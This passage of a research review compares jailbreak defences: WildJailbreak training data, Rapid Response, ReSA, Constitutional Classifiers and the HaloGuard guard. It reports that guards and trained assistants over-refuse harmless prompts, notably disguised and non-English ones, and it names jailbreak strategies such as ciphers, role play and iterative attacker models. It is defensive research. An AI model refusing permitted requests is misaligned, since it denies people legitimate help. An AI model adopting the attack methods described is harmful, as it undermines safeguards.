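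| Safety data | Attack success, plain (HarmBench) | Attack success, web jailbreaks | Attack success, disguised | Over-refusal, plain (XSTest) | Over-refusal, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| All four parts | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
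| Plain harmful only | 5.0 | 49.3 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 54.8 |
| All harmful, no harmless | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 |

Plain examples taught the student to refuse plain requests but helped much less with disguised ones. A student trained only on disguised examples still answered a fifth of the plain harmful requests, even though each disguised prompt contains such a request.

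When trained without the harmless examples, the student refused more than half of the disguised harmless prompts. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest, which consists of plain prompts, rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%. A developer who measured over-refusal with XSTest alone would have missed nearly all of this over-refusal.

Adding disguised harmless prompts to the disguised harmful ones also made the student safer against web jailbreaks, cutting the attack success rate from 44.3% to 16.0%. One possible reason is that a student that sees disguised prompts only with refusals can learn to refuse whenever it recognizes WildTeaming's style. When harmless prompts share that style, the student has to look for the harmful request underneath. Adding the harmless prompts may also have increased the amount of safety data, which could explain some of the gain.

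General ability barely declined. The score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, rose from 5.84 to 6.29 with all four parts. The win rate against a reference model's answers on AlpacaEval fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

In separate runs with 150,000 general instructions, as few as 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made the student much safer. It took up to 60,000 to raise its average rate of acceptable behaviour across harmful and harmless prompts above 95%. Li and colleagues' Qwen3.5 results suggest that newer students may need fewer.

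### Refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for over-refusal that fits these results. For example, a harmful training prompt might ask for help making a video of fake customer reviews. Asking for help and making a video are both harmless, but training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, so the student may learn to refuse other prompts that contain those parts. The team calls these harmless parts refusal triggers.

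To test this, GPT-4o removed the harmful intent from each training prompt and kept as much of the rest as possible. The team used a cleaned prompt only if GPT-4o was willing to answer it. They then trained a Llama 3 model, modified beforehand so that it rarely refused, to minimize

L = α · E(harmful) + (1 − α) · E(harmless)

where E(harmful) is the student's error in reproducing refusals to harmful prompts, E(harmless) is its error in reproducing answers to harmless ones, and α sets the balance.

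The original model refused 3.6% of the cleaned prompts. The trained model refused all of them with α at 1, where only refusals counted, and 71% with α at 0.2. The refusal rate was almost the same for close paraphrases of the cleaned prompts, but fell to 45% for loose rewordings that dropped several details. A second experiment compared a Llama 2 model's internal activity on everyday prompts and found that those it refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered.

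If the student learns triggers from its own harmful examples, the best harmless examples should contain the same triggers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset with 248 harmless prompts made from the triggers. The table gives the results for Llama 3 in percent.

| Test | Original model | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
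|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, everyday prompts (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Refusals, harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| Refusals, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refusals, database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Refusals, hard cases from OR-Bench | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Attack success, SORRY-Bench | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Attack success, harmful half of JailbreakBench | 80.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
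| Attack success, HEx-PHI | 84.6 | 0 | 2.1 |

The matched examples prevented far more over-refusal than a set about 90 times larger, but a few more attacks succeeded. The student still refused more than half of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts, so the matched examples didn't restore the original behaviour. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as apologies, a method that may misclassify some answers.

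General instructions don't always fail this badly. WildTeaming's student trained on 300,000 of them and all the harmful examples, without WildJailbreak's harmless ones, and refused only 10% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The general instructions did not prevent it from refusing disguised harmless prompts, presumably because few of the instructions resembled jailbreaks. Role play, elaborate backstories and long lists of conditions are harmless in themselves, but in a set of harmful jailbreaks they all come with refusals. WildJailbreak's disguised harmless examples work like the 248 matched prompts, with the disguise as the trigger, though this is an inference because Xue and colleagues did not test disguised prompts.

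### One observed attack and a thousand imitations

A training set made before release cannot include attacks invented later, and Piet and colleagues found that a detector left unchanged gradually misses more of them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes watching for new jailbreaks and updating the defence as soon as one appears.

Rapid Response tested the idea on six attack strategies. For each strategy, the defender saw as few as one successful jailbreak. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters summarized how the example worked and wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The team combined the resulting 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat and trained Llama Guard 2 on the mixture. They then adjusted the classifier's blocking threshold so that the whole system refused as often as before on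 the training data.

The retrained guard protected GPT-4o, a Llama 3 model and a Mistral model. With one observed example per strategy, the average attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on variants that the defender had not seen. These reductions are relative, so an attack that had worked half the time would then work 0.2% of the time if it used the same strategy and 3.2% of the time if it was an unseen variant.

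Four other defences used the same imitations, and all of them reduced successful attacks. One was a filter that searched for text patterns written by a language model. After a single example, it cut successful familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but it did much worse on variants. The retrained guard's performance dropped less on variants, so it had learned something more general than the exact wording.

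The number of imitations mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote them. When the guard was retrained only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, the rate was about 1.3%. The team repeated the smaller sets until they were as large as the full one, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples, not longer training. Replacing the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) cut the rate by about 40%, though results did not improve steadily with size for the models in between. The other defences gained little from a stronger generator.

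Some imitations were poor. One cipher example decoded to a clumsy question about secure access to a network, which kept little of the harmful request. Another imitation asked for a household device to warn neighbours in an emergency, although the generator's instructions had called for something dangerous. Because such examples are labelled as jailbreaks in the training set, the guard learns to block the format regardless of the request, which is how refusal triggers arise.

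The study could not detect much of this damage. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly with the retrained guard, but the test used ordinary WildChat prompts that two moderation tools had already screened. The guard's harmless training examples also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may partly have adapted to that collection. They didn't test harmless role play or harmless prompts in cipher. WildTeaming's student refused more than half of its disguised harmless prompts when it had trained only on harmful ones, so the true rate of such refusals could be much higher.

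The approach also depends on noticing an attack soon after it succeeds. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can identify harmful answers afterwards, even if checking them in real time is too slow or expensive. They caution that this is inadequate where a single answer could cause great harm. It suits cases where misuse takes many exchanges or where attackers first try a jailbreak on minor requests. Anthropic, where some of the team worked, listed the same technique in 2025 among its ways to fix jailbreaks quickly. The technique is to generate synthetic jailbreaks that resemble those already found and train a new classifier on them.

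### A new variant of a known strategy

The 93.6% reduction applies to new variants of the six strategies, each of which the guard had already seen in some form.

| Strategy in training | Change in the "unseen" variant |
|---|---|
| An attacking model revises the request repeatedly | Some words also altered or translated |
| A harmful request inside another task | A different type of task |
| An instruction meant to change the model's rules | A second instruction with a similar purpose |
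| Many examples of compliance in a long prompt | More examples |
| Gradual escalation over a conversation | Encoded messages |
| A cipher or character code | A different code |

The first variant adds alterations that the second strategy already used in training. The fourth changes only the amount of text. The fifth combines escalation with encoding, and the guard had trained on both, although with different codes. Attackers do adapt existing methods this way, so the test is realistic, but it doesn't show how the guard would handle a seventh strategy. Training on five strategies and testing on the sixth would have come closer to showing that.

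WildTeaming's tests have a similar limitation, because the disguised test prompts came from the same system as the training examples. The web jailbreaks came from a separate collection, but users often copy such templates into chatbots, so the conversations WildTeaming drew its tactics from probably contained many of them.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a Llama and a Qwen assistant on WildJailbreak and tested them against attacks from other systems. It also introduced its own dataset, ReSA, which teaches a model to draft a short summary of the answer it would give, check the draft against safety rules, and only then answer or refuse. The draft is meant to reveal the purpose of a request even when the request is disguised. The developer can hide the draft from the user.

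ReSA has 80,426 examples, most of which use prompts from WildJailbreak. It adds attacks of three other types, marked with an asterisk in the table. The table gives attack success rates in percent, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

| Type of attack | Llama, original | Llama, WildJailbreak | Llama, ReSA | Qwen, original | Qwen, WildJailbreak | Qwen, ReSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutated human-written templates* | 86.3 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
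| Nested fiction | 47.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 62.9 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Persuasion* | 35.1 | 24.0 | 3.2 | 61.3 | 31.3 | 5.1 |
| Request inside another task | 33.9 | 32.3 | 11.8 | 91.4 | 45.1 | 15.3 |
| Repeated revision by an attacking model* | 73.8 | 67.1 | 30.4 | 89.1 | 72.2 | 28.1 |
| Repeated revision with a branching search | 57.5 | 39.6 | 15.0 | 83.1 | 59.4 | 14.4 |

WildJailbreak almost eliminated the first two types of attack, which resemble the jailbreaks that ordinary users write. It helped much less against an attacking model that revised its prompt after each refusal. Adaptation alone doesn't explain the difference, because the first type also adapts to the target model. The size of some gains depends on the judge. With a different judge, the Llama student's rate on requests inside another task fell from 24% before training to 12% after, a clearer improvement than with Llama Guard 3.

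ReSA's students did better on all three attack types absent from their training, but one of these, the branching search, closely resembles repeated revision, which was in the training set. ReSA's data differed from WildJailbreak's in its answers as well as its attacks, so Cao and colleagues also trained a student on only the 63,000 examples whose prompts did not use the three added attack types. This student resisted several attacks better than the one trained on WildJailbreak's own answers, so drafting and checking helped. The student trained on the full set resisted the branching search and requests inside another task even better, so a wider range of attacks helped too.

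More examples of the same kind improved safety little. In a shorter test, a Qwen student trained on 500 ReSA examples was about as safe as one trained on all 80,426. The test used two types of attack and a third set of prompts prepared against another model.

WildJailbreak reduced these models' abilities more than it had reduced Llama 2's. Average accuracy in mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 61.9% to 54.5% for Llama and from 78.0% to 72.1% for Qwen. With ReSA, it fell by two to three points. Llama and Qwen had already been trained to follow instructions, whereas WildTeaming trained Llama 2 to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests at the same time. Over-refusal hardly changed with WildJailbreak and fell slightly with ReSA.

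### Whole families left out of training

A stricter test removes one jailbreak family from the training data and then measures the student on it. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, using a small text classifier and about 1,500 English jailbreaks. The classifier caught 98.3% of the jailbreaks when the training and test sets contained the same types.

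| Type left out of training | Caught |
|---|---|
| Claiming to be a superior model | 100% |
| Claiming special access | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbreak | 96% |
| Playing a character | 96% |
| Appealing to ethics | 92% |

The first three types belong to a larger group in which the prompt claims powers that the model doesn't have, so leaving one out of training still left two similar types in. The ethical appeals were the most distinct from the other types, and the classifier missed more of them than of any other type.

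The evidence behind the reassuring 92% figure is thin. People had labelled only ten ethical appeals. Another classifier, with an accuracy of just over 80%, assigned types to the unlabelled jailbreaks, so some examples of a "missing" type may have remained in the training data. All the prompts were attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules, and many mentioned OpenAI, ethics or guidelines. Hawkins and colleagues excluded attacks in other languages and those made of seemingly random characters, which would have differed much more from the training examples.

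*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a detector's training data should include attacks similar to the one it needs to detect, but need not include that exact attack. In tests on a Vicuna model, training the paper's detector on one attack that optimizes strings of characters was enough to detect another attack from the same group.

Fomin also left whole categories of prompt out of training. Accuracy on jailbreaks was 70.8% when one jailbreak dataset at a time was left out and 69.8% when the entire category was. This small drop is weak evidence that a new family is hardly more difficult than a new dataset, because the detector had probably still seen jailbreaks. The category contained only two datasets, and several mixed datasets outside it also included jailbreaks. On plain harmful requests, where the two datasets closely resembled each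 other, accuracy fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with the whole category left out.

A detector trained on the other datasets classified 78.6% of WildJailbreak's test prompts correctly, but flagging every prompt would have scored higher because about 91% of them were malicious.

Existing guards can fail on unfamiliar jailbreak families too. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a Llama Guard model with 8 billion parameters blocked 72% of 100 plain harmful prompts, but far fewer when the researchers disguised them using encoding, computer code or a template. Their own guard looks for inputs unlike its training data and updates itself as new types appear. Like Rapid Response, it needs some examples of a new family before it can adapt.

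The best evidence that a student does not need examples of jailbreaks comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which presents a defence that selects and rescales a small number of an assistant's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. The researchers trained it on three families of prompts, both together and separately: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, and jailbreaks found by automated search.

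| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
| Automated jailbreaks only | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |

With AttentionSwitch, training on plain requests worked almost as well as training on all three families. In WildTeaming, by contrast, a student trained on plain examples still answered 57.5% of disguised harmful prompts. The starting models may explain much of the gap. WildTeaming trained a base model that had not learned to refuse, while AttentionSwitch adjusts components that an assistant already has. If the assistant's earlier safety training included jailbreaks, they would not be new to it even if the final step left them out. The result also fits Wang and colleagues'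 argument that models often have the knowledge to recognize a harmful request but fail to use it. However, an average rejection rate can be high even if one family gets through, and a model can use such knowledge only on requests it can read.

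## Constitutional Classifiers: data generated from written rules, then transformed

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers begin with written rules about what is dangerous, unlike WildTeaming and Rapid Response. A model generates requests and answers to fit the rules, and the developers then change the form of those examples in many ways. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports tests of the classifiers on kinds of change that the training data did not contain.

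The classifiers are guard models that block information that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. A person without training would need reliable help with many steps, so an attack that works on one question in ten would be far less useful.

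### From rules to training examples

The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list categories of harmful and harmless content. The version for chemical weapons lists acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. Its harmless categories also include everyday subjects and crimes unrelated to chemistry, which this classifier was not meant to catch.

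A generator model wrote requests covering these categories, then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to each request. Anthropic had trained this "helpful-only" model to follow instructions but not to refuse, so it rarely produced the refusals that Lee et al. and Neuwinger et al. had to work around. Another model filtered out the few that remained.

The team then translated and paraphrased the examples, varied the system prompts, applied known jailbreak styles, and combined several of these changes. The transformations were meant to preserve meaning, so each example could keep its original label without a teacher having to label the transformed version.

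In automated red teaming, the helpful-only model used descriptions of known jailbreak techniques to write more attacks around the forbidden requests, including long prompts and whole conversations. These examples improved the prototype, but the team left them out of a later system because the examples meant to be harmless were too close to the harmful categories. Sharma and colleagues also warn that weak attack examples can make a classifier worse. They recommend checking that each generated jailbreak works on a model without safeguards. Some of Rapid Response's clumsier imitations would probably have failed this check.

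The last ingredient was a pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers. Anthropic collected these from contractors and did not use its customers' conversations.

### One classifier for requests and one for answers

The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the assistant writes it and estimates, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there. In training, the output classifier minimizes the loss

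L = λN + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

where y is the label of the complete answer, pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy used in HarmAug. N is the ordinary error in predicting the next token, and its weight λ keeps the model from drifting too far from the language model it started as. The estimate is

pₜ = (1 − ω)sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

where sₜ is the classifier's score at token t. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The highest score so far is what matters in use, because one high score is enough to stop an answer for good. Training on the maximum alone can be unstable, so the team began with the separate scores and shifted gradually.

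The input classifier's instructions require it to flag any attempt to teach the assistant a cipher or a new language, whatever the message contains, and any conversation it cannot interpret at all. It can therefore block some encoded requests without decoding them. These instructions would also block a harmless puzzle in cipher, and the tests on harmless traffic did not measure how often that happens.

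These classifiers are also much more capable than the guard in HarmAug. Anthropic built both prototype classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected. The later system used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to protect an updated Sonnet.

### Transformations absent from training

To test the later system, the team wrote ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them with combinations of jailbreak techniques, including ciphers, translations and rewording. The techniques came from published research and Anthropic's own testing. The team kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from the helpful-only model, so a prompt too garbled to work did not count as a success for the classifiers.

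The most informative part of the test set contains 5,681 attempts built from techniques and transformations that the team had not used to expand the training data. Some were entirely new jailbreaks, and some were designed to defeat a system with classifiers. Claude blocked 14% of the attempts on its own and 95% with the classifiers. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the success rate with the classifiers as 4.4%, or about 250 attempts.

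The output classifier also usually acted before an answer gave harmful information. In a separate check of 10,000 attacks, only 117 answers contained such information by the point where the system would have stopped them.

This is stronger evidence of coverage than Rapid Response's test on new variants. But all the attempts were limited to the same ten questions, in a field that the training data covered in detail. The test therefore measures whether the classifiers recognize a familiar subject in a new form, and provides little evidence about unfamiliar subjects.

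The 95% is also an average. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details to protect the system and do not break the result down by type of transformation, so the 250 or so successes could be spread evenly or concentrated in a few ciphers or languages. Reassuringly, no single transformation got answers to all ten questions.

The choice of thresholds may have slightly inflated the result. The team picked the two blocking thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts while keeping false alarms within set limits. If the team used the held-out attempts to help set these thresholds, the test was not fully independent, though tuning only two numbers is unlikely to cause much overfitting.

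### Scale and variety

The team trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data. At a fixed rate of false alarms, larger classifiers caught more attacks. For input classifiers, the gap between familiar and held-out attacks also shrank as the models grew. This fits Wei and colleagues' argument that a safeguard needs to be about as capable as the model it protects.

More training data also helped substantially. HarmAug's gains shrank as its data grew, probably because it added only plain English requests, whereas expanding Anthropic's data adds new combinations of subject and transformation.

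Adding more kinds of transformation also generally made the classifiers more robust. This experiment used only a quarter of the full training text, so the improvement seems to come from variety rather than volume. The result supports generating many forms of the same request, including forms unlike those an attacker will use.

### Why answers were easier to judge

As expected, input classifiers did worse on the held-out attempts than on familiar ones. Output classifiers did better on the held-out attempts, and Sharma and colleagues offer two reasons.

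The first reason is that the team held out transformations of the requests, not of the answers. A new disguise can still lead to an answer in plain English much like those in the training data, so the test may be much less novel for the output classifier than for the input classifier. The second reason is that the held-out jailbreaks more often reduced the assistant's ability to write a sensible answer. The team suspects that the odd answers were easier to catch because they looked suspicious. They noticed this in early experiments but did not test it separately.

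Output checking usefully complements more varied input data because a developer cannot list every way to disguise a request, but the answer has to be intelligible to the person who wants to use it. Output checking works less well if the assistant encodes its answer, which is partly why the input classifier blocks attempts to set up coded communication.

The team compared the prototype's parts by sampling the prompts people had used to attack it and replaying the sample against different systems. The comparison shows what the second classifier adds.

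| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Claude with ordinary safety training | about 14% |
| Claude with the input classifier | 2% |
| Claude with both classifiers | 0.5% |

The starting rate is low because many attackers changed the meaning of the questions to get an answer. The input classifier prevented most of the successes, and the output classifier prevented three quarters of the rest.

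### The price in refused requests

The prototype's hardest test came when Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them took an active part, and the team estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Anthropic's later summary mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bounty programme for the first generation, but that may have been a different programme.

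The prototype was also unusable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Refusing so much makes a system easier to defend, so the result of the 3,000 hours may not hold for a usable one.

The later system raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 additional refusals. It required 23.7% more computation. Sharma and colleagues credit the improvement in refusals to a longer list of harmless categories, recalibrated thresholds and more varied transformations.

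The harmless categories also helped stop attacks. Adding examples generated from them to the pool of ordinary harmless data improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. A classifier that separates harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry more cleanly can use a stricter threshold without blocking ordinary users more often. WildTeaming's harmless disguised prompts had a similar effect.

The classifiers block harmless chemistry questions more often than an average over all traffic suggests. In a set of 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is written at graduate level. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the smaller ones had probably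 learned too little chemistry to distinguish difficult questions from dangerous ones.

### Reading the answer beside the request

Further testing found kinds of input and output that the first design handled poorly. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses an "exchange classifier" that checks the request and then judges the answer in the context of that request, because an answer that looks harmless alone may not look harmless next to the request.

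The change was mainly in the design. The team generated training data by the same method as before and used the ordinary input classifier as the exchange classifier, without any special training. Two separate classifiers would each still have had only half of the conversation, even with more training data.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the first design. The team recovered the cost by adding a cheap first stage that screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple detector that reads the assistant's internal activity, like those described earlier. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines two scores:

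z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

The combination works well because the probe and the separate classifier make different mistakes.

Anthropic paid people to try to get each system to answer eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" when it gets the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

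| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

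The final system has the lowest rate, but one finding is too few for a precise estimate. At the first design's rate, we would expect three or four findings in 198,000 attempts, and would see one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence for the exchange design as a whole is stronger, because the three systems that use it had eight findings in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first design's rate.

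The systems also protected different Claude models, and for the last two systems the team replaced half the questions, raised the rewards and gave attackers sample questions with the marking scheme. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the choice of model mattered much. The extra help should have made attacks easier, so it does not explain the lower rates.

The final system judged real Claude Sonnet 4.5 conversations in the background for a month ending on January 1, 2026, and flagged 0.05% of them, which is its reported refusal rate. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the older figure is the increase in refusals in a small sample. The rebuilt first design refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the reduction is closer to a third. Both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

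No one in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, but this does not prove that none exists. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Attacks on the first design often made the assistant less useful, too. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA's hardest questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the assistant's performance less.

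Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular testing by people. They still think generated data could be improved, especially with examples that target the boundary between allowed and forbidden content.

### HaloGuard: harmless twins in 46 languages

HaloGuard 1.0, which Astroware AI released in July 2026, applies the same idea to a much wider range of harms. It is an open guard that reads only requests and comes in sizes of 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Of its 46 policies, 29 describe harmful content and 17 describe ordinary harmless subjects.

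The 2,940 subcategories spread the generator across many topics. Each harmful one also lists words it shares with legitimate requests and names the harmless uses that a guard is most likely to confuse with it. The generator then writes a harmless counterpart to the harmful prompt, with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different purpose. For example, the counterpart to a request for help with arson asks how investigators detect the fuels that arsonists use. Harmless prompts of this kind make up 48% of the data, harmful prompts 35% and everyday requests 17%.

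The developers applied the same principle to disguises by putting encodings, unusual formatting and role-play frames on both harmful and harmless prompts. This keeps the guard from inferring the label from the disguise alone, which was possible in HarmAug's encoded test and Rapid Response. About 210,000 records in the source pool were automatically transformed, for example by encoding. The developers wanted the guard to recognize common disguises and did not try to train it to decode every disguise an attacker might invent.

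The developers also translate each harmful prompt together with its harmless counterpart, which keeps the two labels roughly balanced in every language at the point of translation. They started doing this because an early version, in which they translated only the harmful prompts, taught the guard to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

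They also keep a larger share of the data out of training in languages with fewer resources, from 10% in well-resourced languages to 70% in the least resourced. A larger held-out share allows a better test of whether safety carries over from other languages, but it leaves the guard with less training text in the languages that already have the least.

Translations were also hardest to check there. In a trial with Amharic, the model that verified translations rejected 29 of 30 translated harmful prompts that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. The developers therefore switched off this check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba and relied on filters for refusals and repetitive text. The translated data also contains no prompts that mix two languages, and the developers did not translate the jailbreak framings.

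### What HaloGuard's own tests found

Astroware's developers ran all the published tests. Across seven English datasets, the smaller guard had an average F1 of 90.9% and the larger one 92.1%, against 87.0% for the best competitor they tested. The smaller guard missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The developers reviewed 1,420 errors and attributed about half to wrong labels in the datasets. Correcting those labels would cut the smaller guard's miss rate to 3.1%, but the reviewers applied HaloGuard's own policies, so the corrected rate partly measures whether the guard learned its developers' definition of harm.

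The results by language are less even. The table combines percentages from the pages for astroware's two models, *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B* and *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*.

| Language group | Harmless flagged, 0.8B | Harmful missed, 0.8B | F1, 0.8B | Harmless flagged, 4B | Harmful missed, 4B | F1, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 87.1 | 16.1 | 0.3 | 90.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 86.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 | 88.6 |
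| Arabic script | 22.9 | 2.0 | 85.9 | 17.8 | 2.6 | 88.2 |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2 | 1.0 | 89.8 | 12.7 | 1.3 | 91.6 |
| Indic | 68.5 | 5.8 | 66.2 | 60.7 | 9.3 | 67.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 | 66.6 | 52.6 | 12.0 | 68.4 |
| Average | 23.9 | 1.9 | 86.1 | 19.2 | 2.5 | 88.0 |

HaloGuard misses few harmful prompts in any group, but in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups it blocks more than half of the harmless ones. The published rates imply that about 43% of the test prompts are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 60%. HaloGuard's F1 in these two groups is only a little higher.

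The table probably covers fewer languages than its labels suggest. Its averages are identical to the guards' scores on PolyGuardPrompts, a public test in 17 languages, and match a calculation based on that test's mix of languages, although Astroware presents the table as a separate, internal evaluation. If the figures come from that test, "Indic" means only Hindi, "Southeast Asian" means only Thai, and Hebrew was not tested. None of the seven African languages in the training data has a result.

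PolyGuardPrompts is also a less independent test than the developers suggest. It consists largely of translations from WildGuardMix, and HaloGuard's generator used nearly 50,000 prompts from WildGuardMix's training data as style examples.

The developers attribute the false alarms to a shortage of harmful examples, which make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4% of the English data. But the shares are even lower for the European group (26.7%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), where the guard does much better. A shortage of harmful examples should also cause missed attacks more than false alarms. The cause could be weaker translations or a base model that is weaker in Hindi and Thai, but the developers tested neither.

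Astroware's page for the larger model also contains an apparently older set of figures with the opposite pattern. In that set, the guard wrongly flags only 1.6% of harmless prompts on average, but misses 19.9% of harmful ones in the Indic group and 35.6% in the Southeast Asian group. A higher blocking threshold could explain the reversal. If so, the guard does not separate harmful from harmless prompts well in those languages, and adjusting the threshold would only exchange one kind of error for the other.

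There is less evidence on attacks. On WildGuardMix's own test, which includes disguised prompts, the two guards reached F1 scores of 95.9% and 96.2%, about seven points above the best competitor, though they had the advantage of those style examples. The developers also run weekly rounds in which outsiders attack an AI agent protected by HaloGuard, and they add the successful attacks to HaloGuard's training data. Attackers may encode their prompts but must start from English. The developers have not published how the guard's resistance changes from round to round or a separate score for encoded requests. HaloGuard also cannot check answers, and in Anthropic's tests answers were easier to judge than requests when the disguise was new.
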